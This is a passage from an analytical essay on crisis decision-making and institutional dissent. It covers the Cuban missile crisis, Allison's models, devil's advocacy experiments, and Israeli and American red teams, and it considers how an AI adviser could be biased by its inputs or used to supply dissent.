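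Photographs could have settled the matter, but no U-2 flew over western Cuba between 5 September and 14 October. On 9 September China had shot down a U-2 on loan to Taiwan, and the committee that approved flights feared that another loss would deprive the United States of its best source of intelligence. It kept the planes near Cuba's coast and away from the west, where anti-aircraft missiles were almost ready to fire. Then a CIA colonel noticed that the anti-aircraft sites formed the same trapezoid as sites guarding strategic missiles in the Soviet Union. On 4 October the committee agreed to send a plane, but it did not fly for another ten days. The State Department asked for a less risky option, such as a drone, while the Air Force and the CIA argued about whose pilots should fly. The Air Force won, and its pilots had to learn to fly the CIA's modified planes.

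Allison considered all this normal behaviour for large organisations. The historian Max Holland has since put more of the responsibility on Rusk and McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser. In his account, they chose to look less closely because they wanted to avoid a diplomatic row if another plane was lost.

A language model could have read the refugee interviews in hours and connected the pilot's boast with the ships. It would also have read thousands of false reports, so it might have raised the same alarm every month since 1959. It would have been more useful for listing what nobody had checked, beginning with western Cuba, though only officials could have decided to risk sending a plane there.

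Much would also depend on which documents the AI received. At each level of an agency, officials shorten reports for superiors whose problems they rarely see. An AI in the White House given only the finished September estimate would have had little to question. It would have needed the raw reports, which agencies have a legitimate reason to withhold because wider circulation can expose the agents who supplied them.

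### Which options exist, and what happens to orders

In Allison's account, General Sweeney's warning that an air strike would miss some of the missiles came from the Air Force's planning routine. The ExComm wanted to know about a "surgical" strike on the missiles alone, but the Air Force, which already had contingency plans for dealing with Castro, prepared a much larger attack on missile sites, storage depots and airports. As a courtesy to the Navy, it added the artillery facing the American base at Guantánamo. The plan called for as many as 500 sorties, which bewildered the civilians.

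Air Force planners never studied a surgical strike in detail during the first week. They had classed the missiles as "mobile" and assumed that such a strike would miss some of them. In the second week, civilian experts looked into this and found that moving and reassembling a missile took six days. The surgical strike then went back on the list of options.

An AI adviser might have found the error sooner by asking what "mobile" meant, but this may well not have helped. The mistake made an air strike less attractive in the week when Kennedy was most inclined to order one, and nobody in Washington knew about the short-range nuclear warheads on the island.

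An agency's routines can also shape advice through the form an adviser has to fill in. Suppose a defence ministry asks its AI for three military courses of action, each with forces, timing and risks. The system will produce three, perhaps with an excellent comparison, but the president won't learn from the paper that an embassy had proposed a fourth. Allison noted that an organisation can steer a leader by offering one serious option between two extremes, and a template can steer a leader without anyone intending it.

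Without the agencies' template, an AI may recommend options that are useless because no organisation can carry them out. In Allison's example, Tsar Nicholas II could order only full mobilisation or none in 1914, because his army had no working plan for anything in between. If an AI had recommended partial mobilisation, the idea would have been sensible, but his generals could not have carried it out. An AI adviser therefore needs detailed information about the agencies' routines, even when it is used to challenge them.

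The naval blockade was Allison's main example of how routines affect orders. The British ambassador suggested drawing the blockade line closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time, and Kennedy agreed. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, went to the Navy's operations room to ask how the Navy would stop the first ship. Admiral George Anderson waved the manual of naval regulations at him and eventually told him to go back to his office and let the Navy run the blockade.

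Allison suspected that the Navy never moved the line, because it boarded the freighter *Marcula* 180 miles northeast of Nassau, a position consistent with the original arc 500 miles from Cuba's eastern tip. He admitted his account was partly speculative, and the evidence is thin. He also pointed to a Soviet tanker that had reached Havana, but Kennedy was willing to let tankers through, so its arrival does not show that the Navy disobeyed. Michael Dobbs, a later historian of the crisis, found that the Soviet ships carrying missiles had turned back the day before the famous confrontation at sea, when they were still hundreds of miles from the line, so the line's exact position mattered less than Allison supposed.

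When Allison revised his book in 1999 with the historian Philip Zelikow, they kept the argument that routines had made the crisis more dangerous. Defense.info's *Crisis Management and Decision-Making* summarises their case. The White House could not control encounters at sea because of radio silence and the Navy's habit of pursuing submarines aggressively. On the Soviet side, secrecy kept the organisations responsible for the missiles from knowing much about one another's work, and American planes found the missiles before they were fully operational.

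Model II can make agencies look more rigid than they are. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, attacked its assumption that simple rules produce simple, predictable behaviour. Chess has only a handful of rules, yet nobody can exhaust its possible games. They also gave a mathematical example, in which each decision depends only on the one before it:

*x*(next) = *k* × *x* × (1 − *x*)

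If *k* is 3.7 and *x* starts at 0.4, the next values are 0.888, 0.368, 0.861 and 0.444, and the series never settles down. The rule involves no chance, but its output looks random. An AI trained on what an agency did last year could therefore be badly wrong about what the agency will do next, even if the agency's rules stay the same.

Bendor and Hammond also argued that an organisation can be more capable than its members. While developing the Polaris missile, the US Navy had several teams work separately on the same vital component. If each of *n* teams has a probability *p* of succeeding, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With three teams, each with an even chance, the probability is seven in eight. Separate intelligence agencies offer similar protection against error, but they lose much of it if they all rely on the same AI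 and it misleads them in the same way.

### Bargaining and access to the president

In Model III, officials draw their bargaining power from formal authority, expertise, allies outside the government, and access to what Allison called action-channels, the regular routes by which an issue reaches the people who decide it. The model's best-known claim is that "where you stand depends on where you sit". For example, Kennedy's first budget gave the Air Force about 4 per cent more money, but the Air Force protested fiercely because its share of military spending had fallen.

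The slogan drew objections almost at once. Stephen Krasner pointed out that presidents choose their senior officials, decide whose advice they hear, and can make the bureaucracy produce alternatives on any issue they care about. Robert Art argued that senior officials often see the world the same way. When the United States intervened in Korea and the Dominican Republic, the main advisers agreed that force was necessary, so there was little to bargain over. David Welch also doubted that an official's post was a good guide to his advice.

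Bendor and Hammond added that people who want the same thing may still disagree about how to get it, and will then try to persuade one another rather than trade favours. They thought the ExComm's members could easily have been doing this. McNamara started out relatively dovish although many of his officers were hawkish, and Kennedy seems to have got the blockade he wanted, with no sign of a compromise that nobody had intended. Bendor and Hammond also complained that Model III included so many influences, down to the officials' personalities, that it was hard to say what evidence would count against it.

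Bendor and Hammond thought Allison had been unfair to Model I as well, because he left out game theory. In their simplified contest over Cuba, the Soviets do better to keep missiles out if the Americans inspect closely. But if the Soviets keep them out, the Americans do better to inspect only casually and save the effort. The Soviets then do better to send missiles, and the Americans should inspect closely again. No fixed choice is stable, so each side has to act unpredictably. With their illustrative payoffs, the Soviets would send missiles 60 per cent of the time. An AI adviser with access to every file in Washington could still fail to predict what such an opponent would do.

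The 1999 edition said that knowing an official's post gives "significant clues" to the position he is likely to take. This more modest claim answers the charge that Allison thought posts determined opinions, but it is harder to test. Bernstein (2000), in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, acknowledged the book's influence but concluded that the new edition did not explain the crisis and left some of the original's conceptual problems unsolved.

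Some of the criticism of Model III makes it more useful for thinking about AI. Bendor and Hammond observed that officials gain most from knowing more than the president when he does not realise what he is missing. Open bargaining alerts him that something is wrong, but an official can quietly leave information out without alerting him. There are many opportunities to do this with an AI's output, because someone chooses the question, picks which run to print, and cuts eleven pages to the half-page that the president reads. The resulting summary may reflect an official's own view even if he presents it as "the system's view".

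An AI adviser's influence also depends on its place in the hierarchy. Warner Schilling's study of the 1950 defence budget, which Bendor and Hammond discuss, considered a plan to replace the separate services with commands for limited war, all-out war and continental defence. The reorganisation would not have ended the quarrels between services, but some that had gone to the top would have stayed inside a command, while others would have moved up. The placement of an AI could similarly affect which options reach the president. If the Pentagon's system ranks the military options before anyone else sees them, the president compares the Pentagon's favourite with the State Department's. If a system in the White House receives the full lists, the president might discover that the two departments' second choices would work well together.

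Whoever buys the system also decides what counts as good performance. Allison described how the Air Force's Tactical Air Command prepared for combat against enemy aircraft and scored itself on that scenario, although troops on the ground in Vietnam needed air support. A ministry that tests an AI on its own past exercises may likewise select the model that best reproduces its own judgement. It can then use further training or standing instructions to make the model reproduce that judgement even more reliably. The Carnegie workshop raised the concern that the richest department would own the most capable system, but a poorer department with its own system could also end up paying for advice that repeats its existing views.

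### Does an adviser's post decide the advice?

Declassified records now let researchers test Model III on many crises instead of one. From the Eisenhower administration through the Carter administration, presidents and their advisers discussed using force abroad on at least 61 occasions. The surviving memoranda and transcripts contain 5,404 contributions by 176 people. Researchers sorted 475 passages by hand, trained a program on them, and used it to measure how much each department's advice concerned the adversary's politics or its armed forces. They measured expressions of uncertainty with a list of 96 words.

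State Department officials talked more about politics, such as whether a foreign government was united and how much punishment it would endure. After North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, the State Department scored 0.89 on a scale from wholly military (0) to wholly political (1), while the Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs averaged 0.35. Across all the crises, State Department officials also expressed about 12 per cent more uncertainty than other advisers, though the margin of error was almost as large as the difference. The gap grew to 38 per cent when only State's comments on politics were compared with the military departments' comments on military matters. This makes sense, because an aerial photograph can show where an enemy's missiles are but not whether its leaders will back down.

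The departments' recommendations differed much less. Civilian officials at Defense took the more aggressive position in 30 per cent of the crises and State Department officials in 25 per cent, and in the rest the two did not really differ. This is strong evidence against the slogan in its simple form, at least for crises. Departments may still pursue their own interests, because the comparison left out uniformed officers and covered decisions that presidents were watching closely. A department may well push harder for its own interests over a budget.

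Advisers' own outlooks may determine their recommendations if their posts do not. A larger collection covers 2,685 foreign policy meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, with 1,134 participants. Political scientists estimated how hawkish each participant was, meaning how ready they generally were to favour force. They could not question the officials directly, so they used Cold War surveys of similar people, matched by party, education, military service and other biographical facts. They then identified 950 decisions about adversaries, 702 hostile and 248 cooperative.

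Advisers at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72 per cent more likely to recommend hostile action than those at the 20th. Moving from the most dovish group of advisers to the most hawkish more than tripled the expected number of hostile decisions in a meeting, when the researchers weighted each adviser by how often he spoke. The president's own hawkishness had no consistent effect, although eight presidents are too few to settle that. About 64 per cent of a sample of 258 meetings included some debate, which is more than Janis's work might lead one to expect.

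These results do not prove that hawkish advisers caused hostile decisions, because presidents may invite hawks when they are already inclined to act. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for the topic, the administration and the number of people from each department. Their estimates of any individual's hawkishness are rough, but that alone seems unlikely to produce such a large effect.

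The two sets of records suggest that an AI adviser could be biased in two ways. It would pick up a department's view of what matters from the documents it was given, and its training and tuning might make it lean toward or away from force in general. Sharing documents between departments would correct only the first bias, and it carries a risk of its own because military reports tend to sound more certain than political ones. A system that gives confident statements more weight, or drops qualifications when it summarises, would favour the Pentagon's information even if it had read everything from the State Department.

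### Why leaders may prefer worse advice

The American records cannot show how other ways of organising advice would have performed. In *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), the political scientist Tyler Jost compares different ways using data on 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. Mastro (2025), in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, reviews the book favourably but questions some of its assumptions.

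Jost calls a country's institutions integrated when defence, foreign affairs and intelligence officials share information and check one another's advice in front of the leader. In siloed institutions, each agency reports to the leader separately, and agencies don't challenge one another's reports. Fragmented institutions shut out officials from decisions, who therefore have little reason to collect useful information. A fourth type, dictatorial, is rare. Countries with integrated institutions more often achieved their goals in international crises, and the type of institution predicted success better than whether the country was a democracy.

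Jost's case studies show how this works. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, approved an operation in the Kargil district of Kashmir without any institution that could help him evaluate the army's advice. India's Jawaharlal Nehru sidelined defence officials before the 1962 war with China. Decades later India set up a National Security Council, which Jost credits with preventing some mistakes in the 2001–2002 crisis with Pakistan. In the United States, President Johnson moved decisions about Vietnam out of the National Security Council and into his Tuesday lunches. Janis had seen groupthink at those lunches. Jost argues that Johnson moved the decisions there partly because he feared dissent from the bureaucracy.

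Jost's theory centers on leaders' fear of their own officials. Well-informed officials who talk to one another can embarrass a leader or, in some countries, overthrow him, so a leader may knowingly accept worse advice in exchange for safety. Mastro objects that Jost treats the information inside bureaucracies as clearer and more complete than it usually is. Officials may be wrong even when they cooperate, and leaders may interpret accurate reports to fit what they already believe. Both problems would limit what better institutions can achieve, but neither accounts for the difference Jost found.

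An AI adviser could tempt a leader who distrusts his officials, because it offers expertise without creating a rival. He might consult it privately and stop meeting with them. The advice could improve for a while, but the AI would still depend on reports from the officials he had excluded, and on Jost's account they would gradually stop producing good ones. The same software could instead support an integrated system if it sent each agency's claims to the others and gave the leader their replies.

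### One model, two ministries

An invented case shows how much the inputs can matter. A neighbouring state has moved troops to the border. The president will send reinforcements only if the chance of an attack is above one in three, because below that he thinks they are more likely to provoke a war than to prevent one. The defence ministry and the foreign ministry use the same language model, and both tell it to start from a 20 per cent chance of attack, or odds of 1 to 4.

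The defence ministry has photographs of a field hospital near the border. Its analysts think the neighbour is four times as likely to set one up if it plans to attack as if it is holding an exercise. If the odds of an attack start at 1 to 4, this evidence alone raises them to 1 to 1. The foreign ministry has an embassy report that the neighbour has booked trains to take its conscripts home next week. Its diplomats think such a booking is four times as likely if the neighbour is holding an exercise as if it plans to attack. From the same starting odds, this report alone lowers the odds of an attack to 1 to 16.

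| Reports the model receives | Chance of attack | Options on the ministry's form | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence ministry: field hospital | 50% | Reinforce with one, two or three brigades | Send two brigades tonight |
| Foreign ministry: trains for conscripts | About 6% | Protest, send an envoy, or propose observers | Send an envoy and keep the troops in barracks |
| Both | 20% | Both lists | Send an envoy, put the brigades on alert, and find out whether the neighbour's exercises usually include a field hospital |

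If the two reports are independent and the analysts' estimates are sound, the model has made no error in any row. Its advice differs because each ministry gave it half the evidence and only the options that ministry could carry out. Asking the defence ministry's system to argue against its own recommendation would not have produced the train bookings.

The way officials present the papers could add to the damage. The defence minister might arrive first and tell the president that "the AI" estimates an even chance of war. If the foreign minister then brings a different figure from the same model, the president may decide that the technology is unreliable and ignore both. He would do better to ask each minister for the list of reports behind the figure, which takes a minute and requires no understanding of how the model works.

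### Who runs the systems in use

The best-known systems the American government has announced for this kind of work belong to departments. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced Thunderforge, a project led by the company Scale AI. It is meant to help military staffs plan operations, starting with the commands responsible for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a site where its staff can use general-purpose language models, the first of which was Google's Gemini. The State Department has its own chatbot, StateChat, which employees use for tasks such as drafting, translating and summarising.

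None of these three systems was designed to advise the president independently of the departments. The announcements give an incomplete picture of late 2026, because departments add and replace models quickly and disclose little about what they run on classified networks. But they show a division much like the one in the invented case, with a planning tool on the military side and a general office assistant on the diplomatic side.

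A president who wanted an independent system could place it with the National Security Council staff, who work for him and already receive papers from every department. The staff would need the right to see the reports behind those papers, and enough technical skill to test the system without relying on the Pentagon. The national security adviser would then control which questions the system was asked and which answers reached the president, so the departments would need a way to see those answers and reply.

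## Does appointing a dissenter work when the dissenter is human?

Leaders who want disagreement can assign someone to argue against a plan, have two groups build opposing plans, make departments that already disagree debate in front of them, or set up a unit to look for faults. Governments and companies have used all of these methods for decades, and researchers have tested some of them on students, employees and managers. Most ideas for an AI critic copy one of these methods.

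### How the methods work

Janis wanted every meeting to have a devil's advocate, who need not believe the case against the favoured option. The title comes from the Catholic Church, which from 1587 had an official argue against each candidate for sainthood. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth recounts in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) that the Church dropped the traditional post in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited one of her real critics, the journalist Christopher Hitchens, to argue against her.

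In management research, devil's advocacy usually splits a group in two. One half writes down a recommendation and the assumptions behind it, and the other half criticizes both without offering a plan of its own. The first half then revises, and the exchange continues until everyone can accept the result.

In dialectical inquiry the critics also have to build a rival plan. They write down plausible opposites of the planners' assumptions and work out what the group should do if those opposites are true. The two sides then debate which assumptions to keep and write a joint plan based on them. Richard Cosier, who compared dialectical inquiry with devil's advocacy, saw this demand for a specific alternative as the fundamental difference between them. In April 1961 a devil's advocate would have asked why anyone expected Cubans to rise against Castro, while a team using dialectical inquiry would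 have assumed that Cubans would not rise and worked out how the United States should deal with Castro if he stayed in power.

The political scientist Alexander George thought presidents had little need to invent opposition, because their departments already disagreed. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), he proposed that the White House turn bureaucratic politics into an organised debate in front of the president. This system, multiple advocacy, has three requirements. Each serious option needs an advocate. The advocates need roughly comparable resources, such as information, analysts, skill in argument and access to the president, and the White House has to make up for any gaps. Someone has to notice and correct problems in the process before the president chooses.

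George identified nine such malfunctions in American decisions about intervention and escalation, and several fit the Bay of Pigs. Sometimes only the people promoting a plan have tested its assumptions, as when the CIA officers who designed the landing also estimated its chances of success. Sometimes a president hears an objection and asks nobody to examine it, as Kennedy did with Fulbright's. Advisers may also settle their differences in private and bring the president a unanimous recommendation, so he never learns what they disagreed about.

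George gave the job of spotting these problems to the president's special assistant for national security affairs, now usually called the national security adviser. The assistant would be the custodian of the process. George thought the assistant could not do this fairly while also giving policy advice, defending policy in public, looking after the president's political power or carrying out decisions.

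Sometimes the custodian may only need to request a study. In the notes to *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, George mentions President Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons. Only the Army really wanted them, but neither the secretary of defense nor the secretary of state would accept the political damage from proposing a change. A formal White House request for a review helped bring the question to Nixon.

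In *Multiple Advocacy*, I. M. Destler (1972) of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, replied that George had defined the custodian's role carefully but had paid very little attention to how the custodian would get the power to perform it. George's model was Robert Cutler, who had held the post under Eisenhower, but Destler thought Cutler had far less influence than a custodian would need. Destler also quoted Theodore Sorensen's observation that a president who chooses between conflicting advice is also choosing between advisers. The president will hesitate to overrule a cabinet officer who has staked his prestige on a proposal, and will listen more closely to whoever has to carry out the decision. Even after a well-run debate, the president may therefore side with the adviser whom it would be most damaging to offend.

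Later experience gave both men some support. Moens (1990), in *Foreign Policy Under Carter*, tested multiple advocacy on four issues from the Carter years, including the fall of the Shah of Iran. He concluded that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, changed from a broker between departments into an advocate, the mixture of roles George had warned against. George returned to the subject with Eric Stern in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002). After thirty years of research, they found that the practices associated with multiple advocacy had helped uncover avoidable errors. But governments had applied the system so unevenly that it was hard to evaluate. They thought devil's advocates helped somewhat against conformity, despite serious difficulties in practice.

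A red team gives the job of criticism to several people. Sunstein and Hastie consider red teams more effective than a lone devil's advocate, even when the members are only playing a role, because a second dissenter makes the objection seem worth taking seriously (*Creating contrarian teams*, an extract from their 2015 book *Wiser*).

### Assigned and real dissent in the laboratory

David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan published one of the main comparisons in 1986. Their groups worked on a business case using devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or ordinary discussion to reach consensus. Both kinds of structured conflict led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry led to the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were happier, accepted the decision more readily and were keener to work together again, which matters for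 a cabinet that must keep working together after the decision.

Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, used new data to explain the result. Groups that argued by either method produced better work than the average of their members, while consensus groups did not. The structured argument apparently helped people contribute more, even though they were no more able than those in the consensus groups.

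Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not. It is less clear whether critics should also have to offer a rival plan, as in dialectical inquiry. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, by Valacich and Schwenk, compared the two methods and found that the devil's advocacy groups weighed more options and chose better. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, gave 25 groups a complex planning task and found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer. The 1986 result on assumptions was the opposite, so neither method is clearly better.

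Most of these studies compared an assigned critic with no critic. Nemeth compared an assigned critic with someone who really disagreed. In an experiment she began in 1998, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to choose an award for pain and suffering from eight ranges, the lowest ending at $75,000 and the highest starting above $525,000. Everyone initially favored an award below $150,000.

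The messages each participant received from the others were scripted. In some groups, one of the supposed colleagues argued for a high award. Participants were told either that this was the colleague's own opinion or that the experimenter had asked for it, but the arguments were identical. Afterwards each participant listed their thoughts about the case. Those who believed the dissent was sincere generally wrote more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who believed they had faced a devil's advocate wrote more in defence of the position they already held.

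One possible explanation was that participants did not know what the devil's advocate really believed. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) therefore tested three versions of the devil's advocate. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and the dissenter was an accomplice typing from a fixed script. In the first version, the others did not know the devil's advocate's own view. In the second, they knew that she privately agreed with them. In the third, they knew that she believed what she was arguing, so the only difference between her and the real dissenter was that the experimenter had asked her to play the part.

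That request removed the benefit. Participants proposed more solutions, and more creative ones, only when nobody had appointed the dissenter. What the devil's advocate actually believed made no difference on any measure. The result is striking, but the participants were listing ideas about a management problem and did not have to defend a decision or live with its consequences.

In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Stefan Schulz-Hardt and two colleagues asked 201 employees and managers which alternative they preferred, then put them in groups of three that either all agreed or split two to one. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The researchers looked at whether a group searched mainly for information that supported its favourite, as a government does when it asks its agencies for more evidence that its plan will work. Real disagreement did more to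 prevent this than devil's advocacy did. Confidence was an important part of the explanation, since groups that are sure of their choice see less reason to look for evidence against it.

Real disagreement can help even when the dissenter is wrong. In one experiment, 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates. The task was a hidden profile, meaning that a group could identify the best candidate only if its members shared facts that each of them alone knew. Groups whose members all initially favoured the same inferior candidate hardly ever chose the best one. Groups that disagreed did better, even when no member had initially favoured the best candidate, and they succeeded most often when one member had.

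Assigned and real dissent may also work together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, had groups of three divide money between two alternatives over several rounds. Escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing course of action, weakened in groups that had both a devil's advocate and members who disagreed from the start. The formal role may have given members who already had doubts a reason to keep voicing them.

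Schwenk's favourable results and Nemeth's unfavourable ones partly answer different questions, since an assigned critic can be better than none and still worse than one who really disagrees. The procedures also differed. Planners in the management experiments had to revise their plan until the critics accepted it, whereas Nemeth's participants could read the devil's advocate's comments and carry on as before. Requiring people to answer the critic may matter about as much as the critic's sincerity, though these researchers did not test the two separately.

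### Why an assigned critic is easier to dismiss

Sunstein and Hastie give two reasons why assigned dissent is weak. Listeners discount the arguments because they know the exercise is artificial. The devil's advocate also has little reason to try to win the argument. A real dissenter fails if the group goes ahead with its plan unchanged, but a devil's advocate has done the job once the objections are raised, even if the others rebut them all.

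Nemeth explained in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that a majority is powerful because it is unanimous, and that one challenger can free others to speak even if the challenger is wrong. When the challenger believes the objection, the others have to persuade that person or consider that they may be mistaken. She adds that they cannot really argue with someone who is playing a part, because that person's own opinion was never at issue.

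Appointing a dissenter does have the advantage of protecting that person socially, because the group can hardly resent someone for doing what it asked. Sunstein and Hastie mention Robert Kennedy's appointment as a critic in the ExComm as a case where this seemed to work, although the tapes of those meetings make his role look less clear. With such protection, someone as junior as Schlesinger was in 1961 might have voiced his objections aloud instead of putting them in a memorandum.

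### George Ball, the tolerated dissenter

George Ball, the under-secretary of state in the Johnson administration, opposed the escalation of the Vietnam War. In October 1964 he wrote a long memorandum questioning whether bombing North Vietnam would help the weak government in the South, and urging a search for a political settlement. He sent it to Rusk, McNamara and Bundy, who disagreed with it and did not pass it on. Johnson read it only in late February 1965, after Ball gave a copy to Bill Moyers. By then the president had approved a sustained bombing campaign against the North.

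Ball got a full hearing in July 1965, when Johnson was considering a large increase in ground troops. On 21 July Ball told the president and his senior advisers that the United States could not win and should accept its losses and withdraw. The others argued against him, and a week later Johnson announced that he would send more troops. But four days before the meeting, McNamara's deputy had cabled McNamara that Johnson intended to approve the main part of the troop request, so Ball was probably arguing against a decision the president had largely made.

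James Thomson, an Asia specialist who had served in the State Department and the White House, described in 1968 how the administration absorbed such doubts. Officials encouraged Ball to be their in-house devil's advocate and asked him to speak from time to time. This let Ball feel that he had fought for what was right, and let the other officials feel that they had given the case for peace a fair hearing. George cites this account of the "domestication" of dissenters in his notes, and adds that George Reedy, Johnson's former press secretary, also thought little of devil's advocates.

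Ball believed what he argued. He explained in his memoirs that Johnson called him the devil's advocate so that outsiders who heard of his opposition would not think the administration was divided, and he resented later writers who took the label literally. The label had much the same effect as the instruction in Nemeth's experiment, because it gave listeners a reason to treat a sincere argument as a performance.

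Few dissenters have been better placed than Ball. He could read the cables, he had a definite alternative, and he kept his post until he resigned in 1966. But he reached the president too late to influence the decision on bombing, and probably too late to influence the one on troops. Johnson might have rejected his advice even if it had come earlier, because he feared that a defeat would damage American credibility and his own standing at home.

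### Devil's advocates after the surprise of 1973

Israel has the best-known permanent devil's advocate. After the surprise attack of October 1973, Israeli military intelligence created a small unit to argue against its own assessments. The unit is known as *ipcha mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely". Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of military intelligence's research division, described the unit's work in a 2007 paper for Brookings. Experienced officers, respected by the other analysts, criticised the division's reports and wrote papers on sudden, unexpected changes for the worse. Their memoranda went directly to the head of military intelligence and the main decision-makers.

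In principle, this arrangement avoided many of the usual weaknesses, but it did not prevent the surprise of 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked from Gaza. Little is publicly known about what the unit had warned of. Israeli media have reported that its head wrote papers that September questioning the belief that Hamas was deterred, but the papers are hard to judge without knowing how specific they were and who read them. A unit whose job is to contradict will eventually contradict most mistaken judgements, along with many sound ones, so a general warning in September is weak evidence that the method works.

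A warning from outside the unit is better documented. In November 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for such an attack more than a year before it happened. In July 2023 an experienced analyst in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, warned that a recent Hamas exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel in the army's Gaza division praised her work but dismissed the scenario as imaginary, and she argued back. She was an authentic dissenter with good evidence and a specific claim, but she had to convince officers who held the assessment she was disputing, and she had no way to bypass them.

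The United States also tried to create a devil's advocate after 1973, and failed. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* (Marchio, 2023) reconstructs the attempt from declassified papers. On the day the war began, the CIA's daily bulletin still described an attack as making little sense for Egypt and suicidal for Syria. Three weeks later William Colby, the director of central intelligence, told Kissinger that the agencies needed "an automatic challenge" to their consensus. In January 1974 his deputy, General Daniel Graham, reported that a member of his staff had played devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. Graham also suggested attaching an artificial dissent, labelled as such, to estimates that had passed unanimously year after year.

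Graham's staff then asked current and former intelligence managers what they thought. Many believed analysts should deal with disagreements among themselves, as early as possible. Some thought a devil's advocate would drift toward extreme positions because everyone would know it was an act. One official asked what a policymaker was supposed to do with a contrary view that the agencies had no reason to believe. A few accepted the idea for cases where the less likely outcome would be a disaster, and one former official proposed a "worst case analysis" for such cases.

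The staff finished their proposal in November 1974 and admitted in it that managers were generally most willing to accept the options least likely to have a real impact. Colby's initiative produced neither a unit nor a binding procedure. The CIA created its own red team, the Red Cell, only after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

### The rise and decline of American red teams

The US military turned to red teams after the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Its planners had overestimated Iraq's security forces, failed to see how dismissing members of Saddam Hussein's Ba'ath party could feed an insurgency, and underestimated the rise of sectarian violence. Gerber (2026) reports in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* that the Army opened a school in 2004, the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, to teach planners how to recognise biases and test assumptions. Within ten years many of the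 combatant commands, which run American operations in each part of the world, had adopted similar methods.

Gerber served on the red team of Central Command, which covers the Middle East, in 2012 and 2013. At the time, the command's plans assumed that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after the international mission ended, and that President Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. Her team argued that the Afghan forces might not be able to do this and that Assad might stay in power. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad remained president until December 2024.

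The planners accepted that both scenarios were possible, but without an explicit order they had no clear process for writing a contingency plan. They also had no incentive to complicate an already complex plan, and no rule required them to show the commander the alternatives. Ball's colleagues had neutralized his dissent by listening politely, and Central Command's planners unintentionally did something similar.

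The Army closed its school in 2021 and named no successor. Many commands kept "red cells" that imitate the adversary but gave up the standing teams that questioned the command's own reasoning. Gerber thinks this left an important gap, because a plan can do well in a war game and still rest on a false belief about an ally or about supplies. She attributes the decline to shortages of time and money and to people's dislike of having their work challenged. She served on a red team and wants them back, and she does not measure whether commands with red teams made better plans. But her account of how a correct warning had no effect is specific and believable.

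Gerber's main remedy is to require military planners to respond to a red team's findings. In 2015 the American intelligence agencies revised a directive so that analysts had to state their core assumptions, present credible alternatives and record why they had set them aside. Gerber proposes that planners treat a red team's findings in the same way, and that commanders always see those findings. She would also have planners recheck their assumptions at every revision and use forecasts to detect when an assumption no longer fits events. She wants large regional commands, which plan continuously, to keep permanent red teams, while others could bring in outside reviewers. She expects planners to need such checks more as they begin to use AI, because an AI system can give confident answers based on unexamined assumptions.

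The State Department has had a duty to reply to internal dissent for decades. Nextgov's *Government gets a pat on the back for encouraging internal dissent* (2016) describes the rules of its Dissent Channel, which let any employee send criticism of a policy, required the policy planning office to answer formally, and protected the writer from reprisal. In June 2016 about fifty diplomats used the channel to call for military strikes against Assad's government. The rules did not require President Obama to agree with them, and he kept his policy, perhaps rightly.

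### What effective dissent needs, and what an AI could supply

Effective dissenters in these cases needed access to the same information as the people they were criticising, a hearing before the leader had committed himself, and either protection from reprisal or enough standing to do without it. They also needed to offer a feasible alternative, because a leader who hears only that his plan is bad may still prefer it to having none. An AI could, by its nature, meet part of each of these four needs.

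| What the dissenter needs | What an AI could bring | What only an institution can grant |
|---|---|---|
| The same information | It can read thousands of raw reports quickly. | Permission to see them, including those that agencies guard most closely |
| An early hearing | It can criticise a draft within minutes, before its writers have defended it in public. | A place on the agenda, and a rule that planners must answer |
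| Protection from reprisal | It has no career, reputation or friendships to lose. | Protection for officials who pass on its objections, and limits on who may change or remove the system |
| A real alternative | It can write several rival plans, with the assumptions behind each. | Forces, diplomats and money that are ready to carry one of them out |

An AI could probably help most with the fourth need. Dialectical inquiry takes time because half the group has to build a second plan, which is hard to ask of tired officials during a crisis. A language model could draft that plan while the officials rest, so they could spend their time on the debate. The agencies would still have to check whether the plan was feasible, and they might prefer to conclude that it was not.

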